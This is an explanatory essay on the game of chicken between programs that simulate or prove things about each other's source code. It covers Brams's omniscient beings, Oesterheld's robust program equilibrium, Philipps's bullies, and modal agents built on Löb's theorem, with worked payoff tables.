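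Brams counts 78 different games in which each of two players has two choices and ranks the four outcomes without ties. Chicken is one of six in which the person can guarantee their best outcome, at the being's expense, only if the being is omniscient and the person knows it. In two other games, the person can force an outcome that ranks lower for the being than for the person, but it is only the person's second-best. Both players in these two games would prefer another outcome, but they can't reach it if the person knows that the being is omniscient.

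Foreknowledge is obviously useful in many other games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can foresee the opponent's choice always wins.

Brams suggests that the being may take the loss in exchange for information about the future. In chicken, though, foreseeing a dare saves the being 9 points, because it can swerve instead of crashing. The being loses because the person realises beforehand that daring is safe. Similarly, a responder plays as well as possible against DareBot, but it gives the other designer a reason to submit DareBot.

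In the second edition of his 1983 book *Superior Beings*, Brams (2007) also asks whether a person could recognise a superior being from the way it plays. He concludes that in many games this is impossible, because the being does no better than an ordinary player would in its place. DareBot's designer would have the same difficulty, because SwerveBot and a responder both swerve against DareBot. The designer could tell them apart by their play only if they faced a different opponent.

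### Taking turns to change course

Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by letting the players change their moves. Under his "theory of moves", which he explains in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001), the players' first choices only set a starting position. Either player can then switch, the other can respond by switching, and they continue in turn until someone decides to stay. The payoffs depend only on the final position.

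Suppose both players start by swerving, and the row player considers daring. The longest possible sequence is:

1. The row player switches to daring, which would give payoffs of +1 and -1.
2. The column player switches to daring, which would give -10 each.
3. The row player switches back to swerving, which would give -1 and +1.
4. The column player switches back to swerving, which returns both to 0.

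The players work backwards from the end. The column player would not make the fourth switch, because staying gives +1 instead of 0. The row player would still make the third, because -1 is better than -10. Knowing this, the column player would make the second switch and end up with +1. If the row player started the sequence, it would therefore finish with -1, so it does better to stay at 0. Brams calls mutual swerving a "nonmyopic equilibrium", because it is stable when players look several moves ahead.

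A person who dares can then no longer force an omniscient being to swerve, because the being can dare too and wait for the person to back down. But mutual swerving is only one possible result. According to the textbook chapter *Theory of Moves*, only chicken and one other of the 78 games have three nonmyopic equilibria, and the outcome depends on where play starts.

This resolution works only if the darer can still swerve and a crash does no harm when the players leave it in time. Neither condition holds in the program game. Each program outputs one move, so DareBot can't make the third switch, and a program that answered its dare with a dare would get -10. Submitting DareBot is an irreversible step, like that of the driver in Brams's account of the missile crisis who rips off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. Brams notes that most observers think neither superpower was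 eager to take such a step.

In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) argues that the paradox cannot be resolved in "normal games", and that other divine properties can also be a disadvantage in them. He accepts that omniscience helps elsewhere. For example, two players who each try to get the best outcome for the other can both end up worse off, which an omniscient player would avoid. If normal games are those in which players choose once from a payoff table, Brams and Jordan can both be right about chicken, since Brams escapes the paradox by changing the rules. Players in the program game still choose only once, so the paradox remains.

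### A simple agent against a stronger predictor

A similar puzzle arose independently in research on decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and an AI that can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

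The human doesn't know exactly how the AI works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the AI to foresee this and write 1, which the AI does. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* narrows the range of numbers that players can write to 0 through 3 and compares two choices, which amount to writing 1 or 2. If both players write 1, they get $1 each, and if both write 2, they get nothing. If they write different numbers, the one who writes 2 gets $2 and the one who writes 1 gets $1. A simple agent that knows its opponent is a perfect predictor writes 2, and the predictor writes 1.

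Commenters pointed out that, despite the post's title, this game is closer to chicken, because the best reply to a 2 is a 1. It differs from chicken in that a player who writes 1 gets $1 whatever the other does, whereas a player who swerves in chicken prefers the other to swerve too.

The simple agent doesn't need a perfect predictor. According to the post, writing 2 is better if the predictor is right more than half the time. Chicken with the payoffs used here requires more accuracy, because the payoff from a crash is so low. If the predictor is right with probability a, daring has an expected payoff of a - 10(1 - a) = 11a - 10, and swerving has an expected payoff of -a. Daring is better only if a is above 5/6, or about 83%.

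Commenters disagreed about what the simple agent knows. One argued that it must be a perfect predictor too, since it correctly foresees its opponent's response. The writer replied that it knows only that its opponent predicts accurately and deduces the response from that, so it couldn't foresee the choice of an opponent that predicted badly. Another commenter noted that a player could get the same result by showing their move and leaving the room.

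These versions of the argument assume different things about what each side knows:

| Version | What the winner knows | What the loser knows |
|---|---|---|
| DareBot against a responder | nothing about the responder | DareBot's code |
| Brams's person against an omniscient being | that the being can foresee the choice | the person's choice |
| A human against an AI that simulates them | that the AI predicts well and will reply accordingly | the human's reasoning and choice |
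| A player who shows their move and leaves | that the other player has seen the move | the move |

In every version, the loser learns the winner's move and treats it as settled. The winner's knowledge explains why a person would dare, but DareBot needs no knowledge because its designer decides that it will dare. One commenter on the forum post said that even a rock on the gas pedal can defeat an intelligent driver. Another objected that a rock can't win because it has no preferences. That objection doesn't apply to DareBot, because its payoff goes to a designer who has preferences.

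The name "agent simulates predictor" comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs about each other. When the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the more extensive search, the agent takes only the closed box and gets $1 million. When these advantages are reversed, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

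In the second case, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has done. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whether the closed box is full or empty. The predictor can prove that the agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent loses because it treats the prediction as settled, much as the AI in the number game treats the human's 9 as settled and writes 1.

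A commenter on the forum post suggested that the AI could do better by changing itself into an agent that always writes 9. This would work if the human noticed the change and wrote 1, but a human who still expected the AI to give way would also write 9, and both would get nothing.

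## Programs that simulate the opponent and respond

Swerving is a responder's best reply to DareBot, but it also limits what the responder can get in equilibrium with any other program.

Any program that always swerves against DareBot gets exactly -1 in every equilibrium it belongs to. Call this program L and its opponent X. The proof has three steps:

1. X's designer could switch to DareBot. L would swerve, so the designer would get +1.
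2. X and L are in equilibrium, so X's designer must already be getting at least +1.
3. No payoff is higher than +1, and X's designer averages +1 only if X always dares and L always swerves. L's designer therefore gets -1.

This applies to SwerveBot, AlmostDareBot and every other responder that correctly predicts DareBot's move, whatever method it uses. Two such programs are never in equilibrium with each other, because both designers would have to get +1, which is impossible.

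A program that sometimes dares against DareBot is less restricted. If it swerves with probability s, DareBot's designer gets s - 10(1 - s) = 11s - 10, so the opponent's designer must get at least that much in any equilibrium. The two payoffs sum to at most zero, so the program's own designer gets at most 10 - 11s. For its designer to get 0 in equilibrium, the program must dare against DareBot with probability at least 1/11, and for its designer to get +1, at least 2/11.

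### Simulations that never end

Howard saw that two programs that predict each other by running each other's code never choose a move. This includes two responders. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by studying programs that search for proofs, though they point out that a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does.

The problem would not arise if the designers took turns. Oesterheld noted in his interview with Filan that a program that runs its opponent works well if its designer submits it first and the other designer then chooses a reply. In chicken, the second designer would answer a responder with DareBot and a matcher with SwerveBot, neither of which simulates its opponent.

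Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, introduced what is now the standard repair. With a small probability e, the program plays a default move without simulating anything. A responder with this repair looks like this:

```
responder(their_code):
    with probability e:     output default
    otherwise:
        run their_code against this program
        if it dares:        output swerve
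        if it swerves:      output dare
```

When two such programs meet, they still simulate each other, but the chain of simulations ends as soon as one plays its default. This happens with probability 1, after an average of (1 - e)/e simulations, or 99 if e is 0.01.

A smaller e makes the program more responsive but slower. Oesterheld suggested in the interview that a program could save time by recognising an opponent that works in the same way, picking the length of the chain at random and calculating the result without running the simulations.

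### Two responders crash one time in four

Suppose two responders both have swerve as their default, and let s be the probability that each swerves. A responder swerves by default with probability e. Otherwise it runs its opponent and swerves if the opponent dares, which happens with probability 1 - s. So

s = e + (1 - e)(1 - s), which gives s = 1/(2 - e).

Following a chain outwards from its end gives the same result. The last program in the chain swerves by default, so the program that ran it dares, the program that ran that one swerves, and so on. A responder therefore swerves if its chain contains an even number of simulations and dares if the number is odd.

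| e | Each dares | Crash rate | Payoff to each designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.8% | -0.08 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 11.1% | -1.11 |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 22.4% | -2.24 |
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 24.7% | -2.47 |
| close to 0 | 50% | 25% | -2.5 |

Each responder swerves without simulating its opponent with probability e. If e is small, both designers would do better with SwerveBot, which guarantees a payoff of at least -1. The responders get more than -1 each only if e is above 0.54.

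Each responder plays the best reply to the move it saw in its simulation, but the opponent's real move may be different because the real run uses new random numbers, so its chain may have a different length. The calculation assumes that the two real runs are independent. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* models its players the same way, and notes that their moves are uncorrelated even though each player predicts the other.

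If both responders instead used the same random numbers in the same order, their chains would have the same length and they would always make the same move. They would crash almost half the time, for an average payoff of about -5 each. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who can jointly simulate an interaction between them, and finds that joint and separate simulations lead to different game-theoretic analyses.

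How often two responders crash also depends on their default moves. If both default to daring, they crash slightly more than a quarter of the time. If one defaults to swerving and the other to daring, they never crash. The moves alternate along the chain, so whichever program ends it, the one that defaults to daring always dares and the other always swerves.

Each designer therefore wants a default different from the other's, and would rather be the one who chose dare. This is much the same problem as chicken itself, and reading each other's code doesn't help, because the designers choose the defaults before either program runs.

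The responder that defaults to daring wins this match, but the two programs aren't in equilibrium if e is small. The losing designer gets -1 and could switch to DareBot to get 11(1 - e) - 10 = 1 - 11e, which is more than -1 if e is below 2/11. A responder can therefore win in equilibrium only if it dares without simulating its opponent at least 2/11 of the time (about 18%), because it then dares against DareBot often enough to make the switch unprofitable.

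### A program that copies

Oesterheld designed the repair for a program that copies its opponent's move rather than one that plays the best response to it. In chicken, his program swerves with probability e and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. He compares it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

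When two of these programs meet, the last simulation in the chain swerves and all the others copy it, so both programs always swerve. They don't need identical source code or even the same e, so an extra space, which would make two CliqueBots crash into each other, has no effect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that in the prisoner's dilemma the copying program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs.

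The default action has to be swerving. If two programs that copy their simulated opponent both defaulted to daring, each level of simulation would copy the dare from the level below, and the two players would collide every time.

With e = 0.01, the copying program gets the following results:

| Opponent | Copying program dares | Opponent dares | Payoff to copying program's designer | Payoff to opponent's designer |
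|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copying program | never | never | 0 | 0 |
| SwerveBot | never | never | 0 | 0 |
| DareBot | 99% | always | -9.91 | -9.89 |
| Responder that defaults to swerving | 49.5% | 50.0% | -2.48 | -2.47 |

The copying program crashes against DareBot, as CliqueBot does. This makes DareBot a very bad choice for the other designer, but the copying program's own designer also loses heavily if the two programs meet. Against a responder, the copying program matches its opponent's move while the responder does the opposite, so their moves never settle and they crash about a quarter of the time.

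Unlike CliqueBot, the copying program doesn't take advantage of SwerveBot. Filan thought it was sad that the program cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate anyway. Oesterheld was less sure, because a designer might have a reason for submitting such an opponent. In chicken, for example, a designer could choose at random from a list of programs. The first is SwerveBot, the second swerves only if its opponent would swerve against the first, the third swerves only if its opponent would swerve against the second, and so on. The second program would dare against any program that dared against SwerveBot.

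### A tiny profit from daring

Two copying programs are not quite in equilibrium in chicken with the payoffs used here. Suppose one designer switches to a program that dares with a small probability q. The copying program sees a dare in its simulation with probability q, so it dares with probability (1 - e)q. The designer who switched gets

q - (1 - e)q - 10(1 - e)q² = eq - 10(1 - e)q².

If q is small enough, this is above the 0 that two copying programs get. With e = 0.01, the best q is about 0.0005, or one dare in 2,000 games, and the average gain is 0.0000025 points per game. Daring more than about once in 1,000 games would lose points on average. The possible gain shrinks with e but never disappears, so the copying programs are only an approximate equilibrium.

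The new program profits because a win and a loss are the same size. It gains 1 point over mutual swerving when it dares and the copying program swerves, and it loses 1 point when the reverse happens. The copying program dares less often by a fraction e, so the new program wins more often than it loses. Crashes are too rare to cancel this gain if q, the probability that the new program dares, is small.

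If the payoff for swerving against a darer were -2 instead of -1, a program would lose twice as many points each time its opponent dared in response, and two copying programs would be in exact equilibrium for any e up to 0.5. If instead the payoff for winning were 2 and the payoff for swerving against a darer stayed at -1, a designer could gain about 0.02 points per game with a program that dared 4.5% of the time, however small e was.

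The learners in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* also struggled to reach mutual swerving. When they anticipated each other's learning, they reliably came to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken, some pairs that tried to steer each other towards swerving both ended up daring.

A program could detect rare dares more reliably by running its opponent twice, but this can bring back the endless simulations. If each program runs the other twice with probability 1 - e, the number of simulations roughly doubles at each level. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability that a program ever reaches a move is then at most e/(1 - e), which is about 1% if e is 0.01. The same problem arises whenever each program starts more than one simulation on average.

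A program can safely run its opponent twice if the opponent runs no simulations. Cooper and colleagues use this in a game where one player can send money to another, who then either keeps it all or returns a fair share. The second player's program always returns a fair share, and the first player's program runs it twice before sending anything. Only the second player in that game has to be deterred from keeping all the money. In chicken, both players are tempted to dare, and a program that swerves without checking its opponent's program gives the opponent no reason to swerve.

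### What simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues remove the remaining profit by giving both programs the same random numbers. Each program uses these numbers to decide how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate. It then runs both programs in those rounds and responds to everything that happened, not just the opponent's last move.

In chicken, such a program could swerve unless its opponent had dared in an earlier round. An opponent that dared would gain a point in that round but get at most -1 in every later one. The opponent can't tell which round will be the real one, so daring lowers its expected payoff if e is below 0.5.

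A program that also uses private random numbers could swerve in every simulation and then dare at random in the real game. To guard against this, each simulation flags any program that reads its private random numbers, and the other program can then treat this as a deviation and punish it.

With shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs in which each designer gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. In chicken, the minimax payoff is -1, so mutual swerving can be sustained this way. This result doesn't cover outcomes in which one designer gets exactly -1, although DareBot and SwerveBot reach one of these without simulating anything.

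These programs stop with probability 1, but if e is below 0.5, their average running time is infinite unless they store and reuse simulation results. To produce the shared random numbers, each designer could include a random seed in their program, and the programs could combine the seeds. However, a finite seed limits the number of possible rounds. A program that detected the last possible round could infer that it wasn't in a simulation and safely dare.

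Without shared randomness, simulation can't sustain every outcome that CliqueBot can. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. They also give a test that rules out some outcomes for their own programs. In chicken, the test takes what a player gains by daring against a swerver and subtracts what the player loses when the other dares instead. If the result is above zero, their programs can't sustain mutual swerving. With the payoffs used here, the result is zero, so the test is inconclusive. If a win were worth 2, the result would be 1 and the test would rule out mutual swerving.

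A second result applies to all programs that use their opponent's code only by running it. Suppose a program dares only when its chain contains at least n simulations, which happens with probability a. Its opponent can detect this only when the opponent's own chain contains at least n + 1 simulations, which happens with probability b. The program that dares then gets at least a - b - 10ab. Mutual swerving can be an equilibrium only if this is never above zero, which requires b ≥ a/(1 + 10a).

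Chains that end with a fixed probability e at each step fail this requirement because b = (1 - e)a, which is too small when a is close to zero. This same shortfall makes rare dares profitable against the copying program. The requirement would hold if the probability of at least n simulations were 1/(1 + 10n), which falls much more slowly, but the average chain length would then be infinite. Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, and Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

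### Bullies

Philosophers encountered the problem of two responders before the simulation repair existed. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson wrote "moral robots" in Prolog so that they could recognise each other's strategies, and entered them in a tournament of games that included chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Philipps built on this work in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) to ask which rules of behaviour could count as both moral and rational.

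Philipps begins with the four possible ways to respond to an opponent's expected move. He gives each a name for chicken, and each matches a program described earlier:

| Philipps's name | Against a swerver | Against a darer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soft | swerve | swerve | SwerveBot |
| The Righteous | swerve | dare | matcher |
| The Bully | dare | swerve | responder |
| The Tough | dare | dare | DareBot |

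He finds chicken more troubling than the prisoner's dilemma because being a Bully works in it. He has mixed feelings about the Righteous, whom he compares to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming from the side. He also observes that a credible threat to dare in chicken makes it rational for the other player to swerve, whereas a threat to defect in the prisoner's dilemma only makes the other player defect too.

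When two Bullies meet, their rules don't determine what either will do. Having each Bully play the default move with probability e solves this problem, but chance then decides each Bully's move separately, so they often crash.

Philipps resolves the stalemate between two Bullies by having one respond to the other's rule instead of its move. This "second degree bully" dares against the Soft and the Bully, and swerves against the Righteous and the Tough. An ordinary Bully then swerves, because its opponent is certain to dare. But if the other player also moves up to the second level, there is a new stalemate. The number of possible rules grows from 4 at the first level to 16 at the second and 65,536 at the third. Philipps notes that the number of undecided matches also grows as both players move up.

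A bully at any level gets -1 against the Tough, which plays the same move against every opponent. A bully that swerves against DareBot can't get more than -1 in equilibrium.

Danielson had proposed a rule for the prisoner's dilemma that differs from the second degree bully in only one case. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates with players who cooperate only if the other does, and defects against everyone else, including unconditional cooperators. The philosopher David Gauthier, who favoured cooperating with unconditional cooperators too, called it a "moral monster". Applied to chicken, the two rules give their designers these payoffs:

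| Opponent | Second degree bully | Payoff | Reciprocal cooperator | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soft | dares | +1 | dares | +1 |
| The Righteous | swerves | 0 | swerves | 0 |
| The Bully | dares | +1 | dares | +1 |
| The Tough | swerves | -1 | dares | -10 |

The second degree bully does at least as well as the reciprocal cooperator against every opponent in the table, but it gives the other designer a reason to submit DareBot. Against the reciprocal cooperator, DareBot gets -10, and the Righteous does best of the four rules, with 0. If the other designer could choose only among those four rules, the reciprocal cooperator and the Righteous would be in equilibrium, and both would swerve.

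Two reciprocal cooperators can't decide how to play against each other, since neither can safely cooperate first. For cases like this, Philipps suggests that if two players follow the same rule and it doesn't determine their moves, both should cooperate by default. With this default, two Bullies in chicken would both swerve and get 0 instead of about -2.5, but either designer could get +1 by switching to DareBot. Two reciprocal cooperators would also get 0 each, and neither designer would gain by switching to any of the four simple rules.

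## Programs that act on proofs about the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by searching for a proof of what the opponent will do. When two responders simulate each other in chicken, and one defaults to daring and the other to swerving, the one that defaults to daring wins. If they search for proofs instead, the one that defaults to swerving wins.

### Proofs about programs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can search for a proof of a given statement by checking all possible texts in order of length.

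The usual theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements such as "this program dares against that one" and statements about what PA itself can prove. Logicians write □φ for "PA proves φ" and call □ the provability operator.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for proofs of any length. Such a search never ends if there is no proof, so the programs are idealised to play their default move exactly when no proof exists. The results assume that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

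If a search succeeds, PA can prove that it succeeds by checking the proof that the search found. But PA can never prove that a failed search fails, which follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that □φ implies φ, where □φ means that PA proves φ, then PA proves φ. Critch and colleagues mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that depends on the patient's belief in it. Smullyan argues from Löb's theorem that the cure must work.

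The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and states "if PA proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose PA proves ψ. It can check that proof, so it also proves □ψ, and from ψ and □ψ it derives φ. So □ψ implies □φ.
2. By assumption, □φ implies φ. So □ψ implies φ.
3. This is exactly what ψ states. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves ψ.
4. PA therefore proves □ψ too, and together with step 2 this gives φ.

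PA can't prove that a search fails. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so every search in it succeeds. A proof that some search fails would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless PA is inconsistent. The theorem follows from Löb's theorem, because "PA is consistent" is equivalent to "□(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1", and if PA proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1.

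The limit applies even to obvious cases. PA proves that DareBot dares, but it can't prove that there is no proof in PA that DareBot swerves. A slightly stronger theory, which Barasz and colleagues call PA+1, can prove that there is none. It adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

### Two responders and two matchers

A responder or a matcher can search for either of two proofs, which gives four programs:

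| Program | Searches for a proof that the opponent will | If it finds one | Default move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder A | swerve | dares | swerve |
| Responder B | dare | swerves | dare |
| Matcher C | swerve | swerves | dare |
| Matcher D | dare | dares | swerve |

C is the chicken version of a program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot.

The default makes no difference against DareBot and SwerveBot, because PA can prove what they do. It matters when these programs play each other, because PA can't prove that a program's search fails, and so can't prove that the program will play its default. An opponent can therefore prove that A dares or that B swerves, but never that A swerves or that B dares.

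When A plays against A, each program needs a proof that the other swerves in order to dare. Swerving is A's default, so no such proof exists. Both searches fail, both programs swerve, and each designer gets 0.

If the programs are exact copies, soundness alone ensures that they don't both dare. Copies make the same move, so if they dared, each would have proved that the other swerves, which would be false.

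When B plays against B, each program swerves if it can prove in PA that the other dares. Both do dare, but PA can't prove this because each dares only if its own search for a proof fails. They crash, and each gets -10.

When A plays against B, A dares if PA proves that B swerves, and B swerves if PA proves that A dares.

1. Suppose PA proves "a and b". It then proves a and b separately.
2. The proof of b makes A dare and the proof of a makes B swerve, so "a and b" is true.
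3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that □(a and b) implies (a and b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "a and b".

Both searches succeed, so A dares and gets +1, and B swerves and gets -1. Barasz and colleagues use the same argument, which they call a "Löbian circle", to show that two differently written FairBots cooperate.

Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs A and B search for exist, and an unlimited search finds them. If both searches failed, A would swerve and B would dare, and each program would still be playing the best reply to the other.

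### The default usually decides

The same methods settle all ten matches:

| Match | Moves | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | both swerve | 0, 0 | PA can't prove that either swerves |
| B and B | both dare | -10, -10 | PA can't prove that either dares |
| A and B | A dares, B swerves | +1, -1 | Löb's theorem |
| C and C | both swerve | 0, 0 | Löb's theorem |
| D and D | both dare | -10, -10 | Löb's theorem |
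| C and A | C dares, A swerves | +1, -1 | PA can't prove that A swerves, so C dares; A then has no proof that C swerves |
| C and B | both dare | -10, -10 | PA can't prove that C dares, so B dares; C then has no proof that B swerves |
| D and A | both swerve | 0, 0 | PA can't prove that D swerves, so A swerves; D then has no proof that A dares |
| D and B | D swerves, B dares | -1, +1 | PA can't prove that B dares, so D swerves; B then has no proof that D dares |
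| C and D | C dares, D swerves | +1, -1 | PA can't prove either default |

In seven of the ten matches, both programs play their defaults. In the other three, each program searches for a proof of the one move that its opponent can provably make, so both searches succeed and both programs play the opposite of their defaults. A, which swerves by default, therefore goes straight against B and wins.

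When programs simulate each other, a program can make a threat by daring by default, because its opponent can detect the default and respond to it. The threat fails when the programs search for proofs instead, because the opponent can't prove that the program will dare.

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if it depends only on what is provable about its opponent. They use a theorem of provability logic to show that a match between any two modal agents has only one possible outcome. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to games in which the two players have different moves or more than two moves each, but chicken fits the original definition because both players have the same two moves.

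### Which pairs are in equilibrium

Two copies of C are in equilibrium. C swerves only if PA proves that its opponent swerves, and PA proves only true statements, so no program can dare while C swerves. A designer therefore can't get more than 0 against C, and two copies of C already get 0 each.

Two copies of A also get 0 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because either designer could get +1 by switching to DareBot or C. A and B both swerve against DareBot, so neither program can get more than -1 in any equilibrium.

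C against C is the only equilibrium among the ten matches. A or B could be in equilibrium only with a program that dares against everything, and none of the four does. When D plays against D, either designer could switch to SwerveBot and get 0 instead of -10. When D plays against C, D's designer could switch to C and get 0 instead of -1.

Two Cs sustain mutual swerving by threatening to dare, as two CliqueBots do, but their source code doesn't have to be identical. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different theories, provided that the theories have enough in common.

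C gets only 0 against SwerveBot, though it could get +1 by daring. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. In chicken, it would swerve only if both of these conditions held:

- PA proves that the opponent swerves against PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent dares against DareBot.

SwerveBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot dares against it and gets +1. PrudentBot also gets +1 against A and D, and 0 against C and against a copy of itself. It crashes into B and DareBot. Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium for the same reason as two copies of C.

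The second test has to use PA+1. PrudentBot dares against DareBot only because it searches for a proof that DareBot swerves and finds none. PA+1 can prove that this search fails, but PA can't, so two PrudentBots would crash if both tests used PA.

PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent would play against a third program. SwerveBot and C both provably swerve against a program that provably swerves against C, so PrudentBot can't tell them apart using only proofs about the current match.

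PrudentBot resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, but Löb's theorem settles the match between two PrudentBots, which Danielson's rule left undecided.

### Modal Chicken

The forum post *Modal Chicken* applied this approach to chicken. The writer was new to the mathematics and ended by suggesting that the whole post might be nonsense. One of its theorems is wrong, but most of its other claims are correct.

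The post looks for programs that swerve against themselves and otherwise swerve only if the opponent doesn't. Its first candidate, CarefulBot, is meant to swerve if and only if the opponent dares. A commenter pointed out that no modal agent can follow this rule exactly, because a modal agent can act only on what is provable about the opponent's move. The post actually defines a program that swerves if it can prove that the opponent dares, which is responder B.

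Two CarefulBots crash, as two Bs do, although *Modal Chicken* claims that CarefulBot swerves against itself. One commenter on the post pointed out that the proof wrongly assumes that if CarefulBot makes a certain move, that move is provable. The commenter added that the claimed theorem would make the theory unsound. A CarefulBot that swerved against its copy would have proved that the copy dares, but the copy would be swerving too.

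Another commenter suggested renaming this program BoldBot and giving the name CarefulBot to responder A, which swerves unless it can prove that the opponent swerves. The commenter also considered two versions of A that use theories of different strength, and concluded that the one with the stronger theory wins.

That conclusion is right, although the commenter's proof relies on an axiom that the stronger theory doesn't have. The commenter assumed that it includes the soundness of the weaker theory, but it includes only its consistency. Consistency is enough. Suppose one A searches in PA and the other in PA+1:

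1. PA can't prove that a search in PA+1 fails, since this would also prove that PA is consistent. The A that uses PA therefore can't prove that its opponent swerves, so it swerves.
2. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that PA has this limitation. It therefore proves that the weaker program swerves.
3. The A that uses PA+1 finds this proof and dares.

The commenter also noticed that exchanging "swerve" and "dare" turns A into B. This would mean that when two Bs play, the one with the stronger theory loses, but the commenter was no longer sure of the original proof. The corrected argument confirms that the stronger B loses. It proves that the weaker one dares, so it swerves. Its designer gets -1, which is still much better than the -10 that two equally strong Bs get.

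*Modal Chicken* also proposes a program called AstuteBot. It dares if PA+2 proves that (1) if AstuteBot dares, the opponent can prove in PA+1 that AstuteBot dares, and (2) if the opponent can prove this, the opponent swerves. Otherwise AstuteBot swerves. A commenter found the definition hard to follow, and its wording is ambiguous.

On the plainest reading, the first condition always holds, because AstuteBot dares only after a successful search, which PA+1 can check. So only the second condition matters, and the post's claims about AstuteBot are correct:

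- **SwerveBot:** AstuteBot dares, because SwerveBot swerves in any case.
- **CarefulBot (responder B):** AstuteBot dares and CarefulBot swerves. If CarefulBot searches in PA+1, the second condition simply restates its definition. If it searches in PA, Löb's theorem gives the same result.
- **DareBot:** AstuteBot swerves. If it dared, PA+1 could prove this, but DareBot would not swerve, so PA+2 would have proved something false.
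- **A copy of itself:** Both swerve. If they dared, PA+2 would have proved that each swerves in response to the other's provable dare.

AstuteBot also beats A when A searches for a proof in PA. PA+2 includes the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, so if PA+1 proves that AstuteBot dares, PA can't prove that AstuteBot swerves. A's search then fails, and A swerves.

AstuteBot swerves against C, which dares. It also swerves against DareBot, but it dares against SwerveBot and responders. Philipps's second degree bully follows the same pattern and has the same weakness against DareBot.

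### Searches that have to stop

A real program cannot search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) therefore studied programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for them.

In this version, the statement φ(k) depends on the limit k. Suppose the theory proves, for every k, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the theory proves φ(k) for every k above some threshold. The function f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, roughly because writing down k takes about that many characters. Programs that can use all k characters easily meet this requirement.

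Two Cs with a large enough limit therefore both swerve. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the equivalent match in the prisoner's dilemma, and none got it right at first. In later presentations to about 100 computer science students and faculty, roughly 95% predicted that the searches would reach their limit without finding a proof. They typically reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to contain another proof of cooperation, and so on forever. The proof avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, like ψ above.

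If the limit is too small for the programs to find any proof, each plays its default. Two copies of C then crash and two copies of D both swerve, the reverse of what happens with a large limit.

The limit also matters against DareBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart of D is a program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with an unconditional defector because it can't prove that the opponent defects, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

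In chicken, D does worse against DareBot with the larger limit, getting -10 instead of -1. B does better with the larger limit, because it crashes into DareBot when the limit is 10 characters and swerves when it is a billion. Whatever the limit, A swerves against DareBot and C crashes into it.

Critch also proved that the two programs don't need the same text or the same limit. Roughly, if each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, both will cooperate as long as both limits are large enough and allow for the length of the opponent's code. The theorem doesn't depend on payoffs, so it also applies to programs like C in chicken.

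Searching for a proof in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. But the order of the search doesn't affect the result, and Critch and colleagues point out that programs that checked the proof of mutual cooperation first could finish in a fraction of a second.

A version for programs that randomise looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. In chicken, two such programs with q = 0.95 and independent random choices would crash once in 400 games, for an average payoff of -0.025 each.

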